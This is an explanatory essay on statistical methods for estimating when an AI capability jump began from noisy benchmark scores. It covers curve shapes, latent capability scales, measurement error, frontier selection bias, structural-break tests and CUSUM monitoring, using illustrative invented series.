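# Estimating when an AI capability jumped from noisy benchmark data

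## What it means to date a jump in capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually as the percentage solved. Benchmark scores sometimes barely move for a year or more and then climb fast, and people who forecast AI progress want to know when the climb began and whether one ability rose before another. Suppose scores stay near 10% for several model releases and then reach 30%. The release date of the first model clearly above 10% is an obvious but poor estimate of when the rise began, because it depends on when companies release models and on how far above 10% the analyst requires a score to be. A single lucky score can also make the estimate months too early.

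Dating a jump means estimating its onset, which is when a score, or the capability behind it, starts to leave its earlier level or trend. The end is when it settles into the new one, and the midpoint is halfway between the two. Even modest noise can hide the onset because the score has not moved yet, whereas at the midpoint it has moved by half the jump.

Any estimate of the onset also assumes a shape for the change. In a step, the level changes with no time in between, and onset, midpoint and end all fall together. A slope change is a point at which a trend line bends but does not jump; it has an onset and, within the data, no end. The climate statistician Manfred Mudelsee calls this a break, and in *Break function regression* (2009) he defined it as a continuous function made of two linear parts. A ramp has an onset, a straight rise and an end, with a level or trend on each side. If both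 sides are flat, the expected score $s$ at time $t$ is

$$s(t)=\begin{cases}s_0 & t\le t_0\\ s_0+(s_1-s_0)\dfrac{t-t_0}{t_1-t_0} & t_0<t<t_1\\ s_1 & t\ge t_1\end{cases}$$

where $t_0$ is the onset, $t_1$ the end, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the old and new levels.

An invented series shows how much the shape matters. Ten models come out four months apart, starting in month 0, and score 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 16, 24, 30, 30 and 30%. Least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between curve and scores, gives these answers:

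| Shape | Best fit | When the rise begins |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 11% before, 28.5% after | between months 20 and 24 |
| Slope change | flat at 10%, then about 1.1 points a month | month 13 |
| Ramp | 10% to 30% at 2 points a month | month 17 (midpoint 22, end 27) |

The ramp passes through every point because the example is a ramp without noise. The step and the slope change fit about equally well (their squared gaps sum to 57 and 52), yet their dates are more than six months apart. The slope change's date is early because the last models, all at 30%, flatten its second line. If the series stops at month 28, the same fit puts the bend at month 16.

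In real measurements, the date of a break also depends on the shape fitted to the data. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, fitted several shapes to the yearly temperature of central England from 1659 to 2020. With lines that could change both level and slope at each break, the last break came in 1988. Lines that had to join gave only one break, in 1973, and none on a shorter version of the record starting in 1772. Level shifts alone gave seven breaks, the last in 1989. Shi and colleagues prefer the 1988 fit and found the joined lines uncompetitive, but someone who had tried only joined lines would have reported 1973.

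Mudelsee (2019), in *Trend analysis of climate time series*, advises choosing a model based on the question being asked as well as the quality of the fit. A ramp suits an analyst who wants to know when a transition started and when it ended. The ramp he fits to the warming of the early twentieth century starts in 1923, with a standard error of 8.3 years, and ends in 1941, with a standard error of 8.6 years. He had 95 yearly values, far more than most benchmarks offer.

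### Detecting, dating and explaining

Detecting a change, dating it and explaining it are separate tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. If five scores at 10% are followed later by three at 30%, a change almost certainly took place, but its onset may still be uncertain by many months. Conversely, a fitting program returns a date even if nothing changed.

The date when a jump is detected differs from the date when it happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score per model, fitted a line with a single bend to the leading models' scores, and declared an acceleration when the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. In one artificial series, where growth doubled in 2027, the method detected the acceleration about three months after the doubling. This detection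 delay is the time it takes to gather enough evidence, and it is separate from any error in the estimated onset, since a fit made after detection may still put the bend in the right month.

Dating a jump does not explain it. Shi and colleagues treat finding breaks as a first step toward finding their causes, and in climate records the cause may be only a relocated weather station or a new thermometer. A jump on a benchmark may likewise come from how the test is scored. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts a dispute about three-digit addition, which larger language models seemed to acquire suddenly. Three Stanford researchers, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, replied that the suddenness came from scoring only perfect answers. If a model gets each of three digits right with probability $p$, independently, it gets all three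 right with probability $p^3$. The score then stays below 10% until $p$ reaches 46%, and passes 30% when $p$ reaches 67%, so a steady climb in digit accuracy looks like a flat stretch followed by a rise.

Some researchers don't accept that this explains away the jumps. Jason Wei, who helped to document them, has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that some discontinuities remain on continuous measures. Their dispute is about jumps as models get larger, but it also applies to jumps over time. The date of a jump can be exactly right for the score even if it doesn't correspond to any particular event inside the models.

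Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence about what caused a jump. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that abruptly learned tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. They transplanted a few selected attention patterns (the weights that determine which earlier words the model draws on) from the first saved copy that could do the task into the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one did. The test used single prompts and models of at most 410 million parameters, and the effect depended on how many patterns they moved. Still, the result ties the jump to a mechanism, which fitting a curve to the scores could not do.

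### Random error and bias

Climate scientists who study ice cores face the same statistical problem. Their data series are noisy, each contains an abrupt rise, and they disagree about which rose first. They have also tested their dating methods on artificial data with a known onset.

Slattery, Sime and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating biases during detection of leads and lags between climate elements*, generated noisy 800-year series, each with an abrupt transition starting in year 400. They fitted a ramp to each series and subtracted the true onset from the estimated one to get the error. Because the error depends on the random noise in each series, they repeated this 100 times for each combination of settings and averaged the results. Random error is the scatter of the estimates around their average, while bias is the difference between that average and the true value, called onset bias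 when the quantity is an onset. A negative onset bias means that the estimates are too early on average.

Averaging repeated estimates reduces random error but not bias. Suppose the true onset is month 17 and five noisy repetitions give months 12, 19, 15, 10 and 14. Their average is 14, which suggests a bias of −3 months, but the estimates have a scatter of about 3.4 months, so five repetitions determine the bias only to within about a month and a half. A hundred repetitions would shrink the uncertainty of the average to about a third of a month, and if the bias is real, the average would still be near 14. Bias matters most when researchers pool many events. Slattery and colleagues point out that the bias they found, mostly towards early dates, is small compared with the uncertainty of a single ice-core transition but becomes serious when researchers combine many transitions to get a precise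 answer.

Nobody can measure the bias in an estimated AI onset date from the historical record, because the true date is unknown and the history happened only once. Ho and colleagues tested their detector on artificial benchmark data, but they measured how quickly it raised the alarm and how often the alarm was false. The claim that ramp fits also misdate benchmark onsets is therefore an inference from climate data. The inference is reasonable because the curves and the least-squares reasoning are the same, but benchmark series are shorter and less evenly spaced, so the size of the error may differ.

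### Released models and saved checkpoints

These estimates use two kinds of data. The first is the scores of released models, ordered by release date. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and for trends they focused on the frontier series, the models that set a new best when released. Such data have real calendar dates, which most forecasters want, but they also have gaps, and neighbouring models differ in size, training data and method at once.

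Checkpoints are copies of a model that its developers save during training. A jump between checkpoints is dated in training steps or in tokens, the word fragments a model reads, and researchers can repeat the whole run with a different random starting point. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten runs per size and 154 checkpoints per run, one every 1,000 steps for most of training. The same ability appeared at quite different steps in different runs of the same size, and it never appeared in some runs of the smaller models. Researchers can't see this variation in released models because a company normally publishes only one run.

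Checkpoint studies use "emergence" for different kinds of date. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted connected straight lines to a curve of 30 checkpoints and took the first bend, which marks an onset. Baherwani and colleagues found the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and set the date midway between it and the previous one. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the change to a right answer is therefore at most 500 steps from the recorded date. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses the point at which accuracy reaches 0.5 and stays there for three checkpoints.

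These definitions agree when a rise is nearly vertical, but they can disagree about which of two changes came first if the rise is slow. Aoyama and colleagues tracked one copying skill with four measures and saw accuracy rise slightly later than the other three. Accuracy counts only the model's first choice, so it doesn't change when the right token moves from last place among 50,257 candidates to second. In *The Geometric Anatomy*, lowering the accuracy threshold changed which easy tasks counted as having an early internal warning sign, while the result for hard tasks held at every threshold tried.

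### What forecasters use the dates for

Dating a jump can help identify its cause. A new training method cannot have started a rise that was already under way, so a difference of a few months can rule the method out, or appear to. Ho and colleagues fitted a bend to frontier progress, and it falls several months before the first reasoning models, which many people credit with the acceleration of 2024. Either something else started the acceleration or the fitted date is too early.

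Extrapolation needs a start date too. If a score has climbed 20 points and is still climbing, an onset ten months ago implies 2 points a month and an onset twenty months ago implies 1, so the two forecasts for a year ahead differ by 12 points. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a regulatory threshold that depends on dates. A company would cross it when the capability gain between its frontier models, divided by the time between them, is at least five times a reference rate over a gap of at least three months. With a reference rate of 0.4 points a month, a gain of 6 points in three months meets the threshold, but the same gain over four months is only 1.5 points a month, below the required 2. The proposal would ideally use the date training finished, and using the release date instead could easily change the gap by a month.

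The assumed curve matters as much as the date. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), S-shaped curves put the inflection point of one component, the capability of base models without added reasoning, just after September 2024. They forecast a plateau, while an exponential curve forecasts ever faster growth. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, so it is more like the midpoint of a rise than the start. The case for the S-curve rests on how well it matches the few models used to fit it, which is weak support for a forecast.

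The last use is as a warning. If one capability, or some internal signal, reliably rises before a dangerous one, developers can watch for it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, trained 30 very small language models in which such a signal crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before the ability to copy repeated sequences appeared. Claims of this kind are claims about a lag, the onset of one series minus the onset of another, with a negative value when the first rose earlier. (Howe dates threshold crossings instead of fitted onsets, and counts the warning time as positive.)

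The estimated lag between two jumps is the difference between their estimated dates, so any bias in either date affects it. Equal biases cancel, but Slattery and colleagues found that the bias differs between climate variables because their noise and the shape of their rise differ. Suppose two capabilities rise in the same month, and the fit dates the noisier one five months early on average and the other one month early. On average, the noisier one will then appear to rise four months before the other. Pooling more pairs with the same noise narrows the error bar but doesn't remove this bias.

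## Preparing the scores: scale, measurement error and release dates

A percentage score must stay between 0 and 100, so it can't climb at a constant rate for long. While a benchmark's questions are far too hard, better models barely score higher than worse ones. The score then climbs quickly as models become able to solve the questions, and flattens when few are left. A ramp fitted to such a score will have an onset even if the underlying ability improved at a constant pace.

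### From scores to latent capability

The combined score that Ho and colleagues computed for each model avoids this by estimating latent capability, an ability that nobody can observe directly. Their equation is

$$\text{expected score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the latent capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, meaning the capability at which the expected score is 50%. The steepness $\alpha_b$ sets how fast the expected score rises as capability passes that difficulty. It is high when all the questions are about equally hard and low when they range from easy to very hard.

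The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1. A least-squares program then adjusts them all together, with a small penalty on large values. The scores cover fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models would have linked the benchmarks only weakly.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and steepness 1. A one-unit gain would then take a model from 50% to 73% on WinoGrande. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this scale, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The frontier series rises by about 0.55 units a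 year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

If capability grows at exactly 0.55 units a year and a benchmark has a steepness of 5, a value assumed for illustration, the quantity inside $\sigma$ rises by 5 × 0.55 = 2.75 a year. It must rise by 5.89 for the score to go from 5% to 95%, which takes about 2.1 years.

| Months before (−) or after (+) capability reaches the difficulty | −24 | −18 | −12 | −6 | 0 | +6 | +12 |
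|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |

The score gains about one point in the first six months and 30 points in the six months before the midpoint. On a chart this looks like a breakthrough, although capability grew by the same amount in both periods. The climb would take 13 months with a steepness of 10 and more than five years with a steepness of 2.

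This S-curve has no exact onset because it rises gradually from 0%. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, which stays at 0%, rises at a constant rate and stops at 100%. It predicted held-out scores about as well. With the clipped line, even steady growth in capability produces a sharp onset, on the date when the best models reached the bottom of the benchmark's range. That date depends as much on which questions the benchmark includes as on how AI capability grew.

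An analyst with only one benchmark can still remove most of the distortion by plotting the log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, instead of the score $s$. If the equation holds, steady growth in capability gives a straight line whatever the benchmark's difficulty and steepness, and a real acceleration bends it. The analyst should first correct the scores for guessing and faulty questions. Epoch AI, where Ho works, points out that a weak model scores about 25% on four-option multiple choice by guessing. If faulty questions limit the top score to 95%, a raw score of 60% is halfway between 25% and 95%, so the analyst should treat it as 50%.

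The equation gives each model one number for ability, but models specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. An onset in the combined score may therefore come from a gain in whichever skill the available benchmarks emphasise.

Difficulty is also hard to estimate when few models score well, because a low score fits many combinations of difficulty and steepness. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated difficulty for the newest benchmarks. If the best model scores 1%, a steepness of 5 puts the 50% mark 0.92 units away, or 20 months at the usual pace, and a steepness of 2.5 puts it twice as far away. We cannot tell from the 1% score alone which steepness is right. Errors in estimating difficulty also affect which of two capabilities appears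 to rise first.

### Whether the metric makes the jump

Researchers have argued about this distortion since 2023 in the debate over emergent abilities, which appear in large models and seem absent in smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, applies its argument about scoring to BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, as well as to three-digit addition. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other counting only whether the correct option had the highest probability.

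The researchers then held the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. On multiplication and addition, GPT-3 models that had seemed to jump in accuracy improved smoothly when the score counted how many tokens were wrong. Small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance once the researchers generated more test questions. More questions help because a model that can solve 1% of problems has a 37% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100.

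The choice of metric can also change the estimated date of a jump. Suppose a model's accuracy on each step of a task starts at 30% and rises by 2 points a month, and the test counts only answers with every step right. The score passes 10% after about 8 months on a three-step test and about 25 months on a ten-step test, although the skill is the same. If steps succeed independently, taking the cube root of the three-step score or the tenth root of the ten-step score recovers the steady rise in per-step accuracy.

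In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei insisted on the importance of getting the right answer. He also argued that a smoother measure would matter if it predicted when the exact-match score would rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He pointed to a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, where even cross-entropy loss, a continuous penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, had a large kink. His insistence on the right answer is about which date is useful, so a forecaster can accept it and still ask whether anything changed inside the models.

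Schaeffer and colleagues supported the metric argument with an emergence score that divides the range of results by the median step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises this score using the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is 70 points.

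Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the explanation on models they had trained with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on two multiple-choice exams stayed at the level of guessing until the models' average loss on their training text fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same threshold. Performance improved gradually after that, so this is evidence for an onset rather than a step. Another continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), had already been improving before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this score can improve without a model getting better at the task.

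More recent work suggests that some jumps are real but happen at random times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points to add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, models that could do it and models that mostly could not, and the clusters remained when a continuous loss replaced accuracy. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. Someone who trained one model per size could see a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the starting points.

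A model can also change abruptly within a single training run. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability a model assigned to the correct next token, which stayed very low until it rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted together during training, although these describe the text a model produces, not the problems it can solve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not others, and that researchers still can't tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

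The best evidence for real jumps comes from single training runs of fairly small models, often on one narrow task. Benchmark scores tracked over several releases, by contrast, average hundreds of questions and compare models trained in different ways. If each question flipped abruptly from unsolved to solved, but on a different date, the average would still rise smoothly. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence of how models learn, and a sharp one may come from the scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, the prompt or the subset of questions changes, and whether a mechanism explains it. The first three checks can also be applied to an estimated onset date. If the date moves by six months when only the metric changes, its uncertainty is at least that large.

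### Do distances in capability mean anything?

Converting scores to latent capability removes the floor and the ceiling, but equal distances on the new scale may not be equal amounts of ability. The logistic curve sets those distances, and the fit assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Another S-curve with thinner tails could fit nearly as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. Benchmark builders also choose questions that current models just fail to answer, so the benchmarks used to set the scale change along with the models.

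Ho and colleagues found that latent capability closely tracks the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Time horizon therefore offers a second scale for capability. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year in latent capability corresponds to a time horizon that multiplies by about 7.6 every year. The same progress is a straight line on the first scale and an ever steeper curve on the second, and nothing in the scores makes either scale the correct one.

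Ho and colleagues' scale ranks models in an order that agrees with users' experience. It is also fairly stable. When they dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale, the yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. This stability makes the scale useful for forecasting, but the refits all used the same logistic curve, so they could not have revealed a problem with the curve itself.

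Smoothly stretching the score scale doesn't change the date when a constant capability starts to rise, or the date of a sudden step. But stretching the upper part of the scale can create or remove a bend in a line that was already rising. A claim about when a capability began to rise from a flat level is therefore more reliable than a claim about when it began to accelerate, provided that the scores weren't flat only because the test was too hard to register earlier progress.

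### Measurement error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its builders could have asked. If a model would solve a share $p$ of that larger pool, its score on $n$ independently chosen questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p$ = 10% and $n$ = 100 the standard error is 3 points, so a model whose true rate is 10% will usually score between 4% and 16%. Four times as many questions would halve the error. For dating, the same error is easier to judge in months. With a steepness of 5 and growth of 0.55 units a year, it works out as follows for 100 questions:

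| True rate | Standard error in points | Standard error in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.9 |

Near the floor of the scale, the error in points is smallest but the error in time is largest. Estimating an onset means working with scores in that region.

Because all the models answer the same questions, they share part of the measurement error. An unusually easy set of questions raises the whole series without making it more jagged. The best way to compare two models is to count the questions that one solved and the other missed. Suppose a later model solves eight of 100 questions that an earlier one missed, and misses two that the earlier one solved. The gain is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1. If the two models had scored 10% and 16% on separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error would have been 4.7.

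Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. Five runs scoring 8, 12, 11, 9 and 10% have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and their average has a standard error of 0.7 points from this randomness. More runs reduce this error, but they don't replace a larger test. If a model always solves the same ten questions out of 100, every run gives exactly 10%, but the 3-point error from the choice of questions remains.

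The prompt and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps) also affect the score. Ho and colleagues took many results from outside sources, which generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. They kept the highest score when a model was evaluated in several settings. If four settings differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average, and this bias tends to grow with the number of settings tested. Running models from before and after the suspected onset with the same few prompts and scaffolds gives an estimate of how much scores vary between settings, and averaging each model's scores avoids the bias.

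The inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use to answer. In the capability table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 2.22 with a thinking budget of 64K, and Claude Opus 4 scores 2.26 with a budget of 16K. The difference of 0.04 reflects both the models and their budgets. If budgets grow over the years, they add a trend to the series that averaging will not remove. An analyst can test each model at several fixed budgets and check whether the onset changes.

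Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data. It is a particular problem for dating a jump because only models trained after a benchmark's publication can have seen its published questions, so contamination can produce a rise in scores that begins soon after publication. The usual check is to compare scores on the old questions with scores on new ones of the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues checked more broadly for test-specific tuning and selective reporting. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report than on those they do not, which is roughly two and a half months of progress. About a fifth of random splits of the benchmarks gave a gap at least as large, so the difference may be due to chance, but the result does not rule out an effect of that size.

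Questions with wrong answer keys or unclear wording keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Checking a random sample by hand shows roughly how common they are. If 5 questions out of 50 are faulty, the estimated fault rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Faulty questions affect estimates of when a rise ended or reached its midpoint more than estimates of when it began.

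Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 3 points from the choice of questions, 1.6 from a single run and 2 from the prompt give a total error of about 3.9 points. For a jump from 10% to 30%, dividing this typical random variation by the 20-point jump gives a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.2. Budget growth and contamination don't belong in this sum because they push scores in one direction.

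The error bars that Ho and colleagues draw around each model's capability show how far that one estimate can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. This is a check on sensitivity, so the bars should not be used as standard errors.

### What release dates hide

Even perfect scores would leave the date uncertain because models are released only occasionally. Suppose one model scores 10% in March and the next scores 24% in September, both without error. The ability to do better than 10% arrived sometime in those six months. The midpoint, which Baherwani and colleagues use between checkpoints, could be wrong by up to three months. If every date in the gap is equally likely, the standard deviation of the error is the gap divided by $\sqrt{12}$, or about 1.7 months.

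Pooling all companies' models shortens the gaps between releases but mixes different training methods. It also spaces the data less evenly, since releases tend to come in clusters. Ordinary least squares gives every model the same weight, so a quarter with eight releases counts eight times as much as a quarter with one, even if six of the eight are variants of a single model. Variants share strengths and get the same questions right by luck, so the noise is autocorrelated, meaning that neighbouring scores tend to err in the same direction. Keeping one model per family reduces this autocorrelation.

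Models are also released after training ends, sometimes many months later. A constant delay would shift every date equally and leave the lags between capabilities unchanged, but a varying delay can reverse the order of models. For example, a model that finishes training in January and is released in October comes out three months after one that finishes in May and is released in July, even though its training ended four months earlier. When companies disclose the date training finished, that date is better for studying causes. The release date is better for studying when the public could use an ability, and an onset based on it should be labeled as release-based.

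### Why record scores are lucky scores

Forecasters often plot only the frontier series, since they care about the best models available. But a score sets a record partly because the model is good and partly because it was lucky, so a series of record scores tends to overstate how good the models are.

If ten models are released one after another, each with a true rate of 10% and a standard error of 3 points, on average about three of them will set a record, counting the first. The best score so far, which is the frontier series, will average 10% after one model, 13.5% after five and 14.6% after ten. The series rises by nearly 5 points although the models have not improved, and a curve fitted to it may put an onset among the early releases.

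Luck can also delay an apparent onset. If a model with a true rate of 10% scores 16% early on, a later model with a true rate of 14% will probably not beat that score and will drop out of the series. The frontier then looks flat until a clearly better model arrives.

Ho and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing frontier models by their combined capability, estimated from at least four benchmarks, so one lucky test counts for less. Some bias remains, because a model whose capability is slightly overestimated is still more likely to be chosen. It is cleaner to choose models without looking at the scores under study, for example by taking each company's flagship or the leaders on other benchmarks. If only record-holders are available, retesting them on new questions and fitting to the second scores removes the luck in the first scores.

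## Deciding whether there was a change at all

Once the scores are ready, the analyst compares two explanations of them: one trend throughout, or a trend with a change in it. The simpler explanation should allow for growth, because AI scores usually rise anyway, and almost any rising series looks like a step if the only alternative is a flat line. For a score or capability $y$ at release date $t$, with a possible change at date $\tau$, the usual candidates are:

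| Candidate | Formula | Coefficients, not counting the date |
|---|---|---|
| One trend | $a+bt$ | 2 |
| Step on a trend | $a+bt$, plus $d$ from $\tau$ onwards | 3 |
| Slope change | $a+bt+c\max(0,\,t-\tau)$ | 3 |
| Two separate trends | $a_1+b_1t$ before $\tau$, $a_2+b_2t$ after | 4 |

The last three include the first as a special case, so they always fit at least as well. The F statistic measures whether they fit better by more than noise would explain:

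$$F=\frac{(R_0-R_1)/q}{R_1/(n-p)}$$

Here $R_0$ is the sum of squared gaps between the scores and a single trend, $R_1$ is the same sum for the candidate, $q$ is the number of extra coefficients in the candidate, $n$ is the number of scores, and $p$ is the total number of coefficients in the candidate.

The ten invented scores used earlier stay at 10% for five releases and then go 16, 24, 30, 30, 30. With one straight line fitted to all ten, the squared gaps between the scores and the line add up to 128. Fitting one line to the first six scores and another to the last four reduces that total to 28, so $F$ is 10.8. If the analyst had chosen that dividing point in advance, and the noise were independent, normal and constant in size, a single trend would give an $F$ at least that large about 1% of the time.

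A high $F$ is evidence against a single straight line, but that doesn't establish a break. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* separates AI progress into two component technologies, base models and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. Such data can favour a bent line over a straight one even though both components changed smoothly. Including a smooth curve, such as a quadratic, among the candidate models helps avoid mistaking curvature for a break.

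### Allowing for the search

The 1% figure is too low because the fitting program tried every possible dividing point and kept the best, rather than testing one chosen in advance.

Suppose the scores of eight models differ only by noise. The chance that the last three models have the three highest scores is 1 in 56, or 1.8%. But an analyst looking for a step anywhere would also see one if the last two or the last five beat all the others. The chance that there is some dividing point, with at least two scores on each side, where every later score beats every earlier one is 9.6%, more than five times as large.

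Ordinary F tables don't allow for this. They apply only when the extra coefficients are the sole difference between the explanations. Here the date differs too, and if nothing changed there is no date to estimate. The standard fix, called the sup-F test, is to compute $F$ at every permitted date, take the largest, and compare it with the largest $F$ that a similar search finds when nothing has changed. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) describes this as the most popular test for a break at an unknown date and credits Donald Andrews with deriving its large-sample distribution in 1993. According to the econometrician Stanislav Anatolyev, researchers usually take the thresholds from Andrews's tables, which come from large simulations and depend on how many coefficients may change and how much of the series the search leaves out. For one coefficient, with 15% of the data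 left out at each end, the 5% threshold is nearly 9, compared with 3.84 for a date fixed in advance.

The search leaves out the ends of the series because it needs some scores on each side of a date. It therefore can't detect a jump in the last two releases, which is a problem for forecasters, who care most about recent changes. Nielsen and Whitby propose a related test that leaves out only the early part of the series. It takes the largest of a sequence of one-step tests, so it can respond to the newest score, although a single outlier could also trigger it.

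The error is quick to bound for a short series. If each side of the ten-score example must contain at least three scores, there are five possible dividing points, so the true probability is at most five times the ordinary one. It therefore lies between 1% and about 5%, and evidence that looked strong may only just reach the usual threshold.

Simulation gives a better estimate of how often noise alone would produce an apparent change. The analyst fits a single trend to the real scores and uses it to generate a few thousand artificial series with the same release dates and realistic noise but no change. The analyst then runs the full search on each series and notes the largest $F$ value. If 30 of 1,000 artificial series have a largest $F$ at least as high as the real one, the probability of getting a value that high without a change is about 3%. The simulation must copy every choice that could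 make a change appear where there was none. For example, if the real series contains only record-setting models, the program should generate scores for all the models and then select the record-setting ones.

O'Reilly and Whelan found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the size of the noise varies or when the explanatory variables are highly persistent, meaning that each value stays close to the one before. Benchmark noise does vary in size, because a score's standard error depends on the model's true success rate. O'Reilly and Whelan recommend a wild bootstrap. In its simplest form, the program keeps each gap between score and trend at its original date but flips its sign at random, so noisy periods stay noisy. If the series includes several variants of one model, flipping the signs of their gaps together preserves the errors they share.

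### Penalties and predictions

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) lets an analyst compare all the shapes at once. A common form is $n\ln(R/n)+k\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of scores, $R$ is the sum of squared gaps, and $k$ is the number of coefficients, including the date. A lower BIC is better. In the ten-score example, a single line has a BIC of 30.1 and a flat stretch followed by a rising line has a BIC of 23.5, which clearly favors a change.

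The penalty is too weak for short series, however, because searching for a date improves the fit more than adding an ordinary coefficient does. With ten scores, a step beats a flat level on BIC once its $F$ passes 4.7. An ordinary F test at the 5% level would require 5.3 even if the date had been fixed in advance. With 100 scores, BIC requires an $F$ of about 9.5, which is slightly stricter than the largest-F test. So BIC guards reasonably well against false steps in a long series but poorly in a series of ten.

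Time-ordered cross-validation compares predictions instead. The analyst fits each shape to the early scores, predicts the next one, adds it to the data and repeats. Ordinary cross-validation leaves out scores at random, so it can use a model from 2026 to predict one from 2025, which is no test of forecasting. Starting from the first seven of the ten scores, the predictions are:

| Release | Actual score | One line | Flat, then rising |
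|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth | 30 | 20.6 | 32.0 |
| Ninth | 30 | 27.2 | 37.3 |
| Tenth | 30 | 31.2 | 38.2 |

The single line has the lower squared error, the opposite of the BIC result, even though the scores plainly jumped. This happens because the scores level off at 30%, which has no bearing on whether a rise began earlier. With only three predictions, one such accident is enough to decide the comparison. Starting the predictions earlier would add more of them but not much information, because the rising line has no data to fit until the rise has begun.

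But with enough questions and models, even a trivial change passes all these tests. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the level never moved more than a chosen tolerance away from its earlier average. The method compares that average with the averages of later stretches of every length. It gives long stretches more weight because their averages are more precise, and it includes a correction to keep the many short stretches from dominating by chance. The tolerance could be the Paris Agreement's 1.5 degrees for climate data, or 5 points for a benchmark that had been flat. If no tolerance is obvious, the analyst can report the largest one at which the test still finds a change. The test doesn't assume that the change was sudden, but it doesn't estimate when the change began.

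### Watching for a change as scores arrive

All these methods look back at a finished series. Forecasters also want to notice a change soon after it starts, which is the aim of quality control in factories. A common tool there is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each new model, the analyst computes $z$, the score minus the prediction from the old trend, divided by the typical size of the noise, and updates a running total:

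$$S=\max(0,\ \text{previous } S+z-0.5)$$

The total starts at 0, and an alarm sounds when it goes above 4. Suppose five releases arrive:

| Release | $z$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second | −0.4 | 0 |
| Third | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 1.8 | 4.3 |

The alarm comes at the fifth release, but the usual estimate of the change date is the first release after $S$ was last at zero, which is the third. If releases are four months apart, the detection delay is eight months. None of the five scores would stand out alone, since $z$ never gets far above 2.

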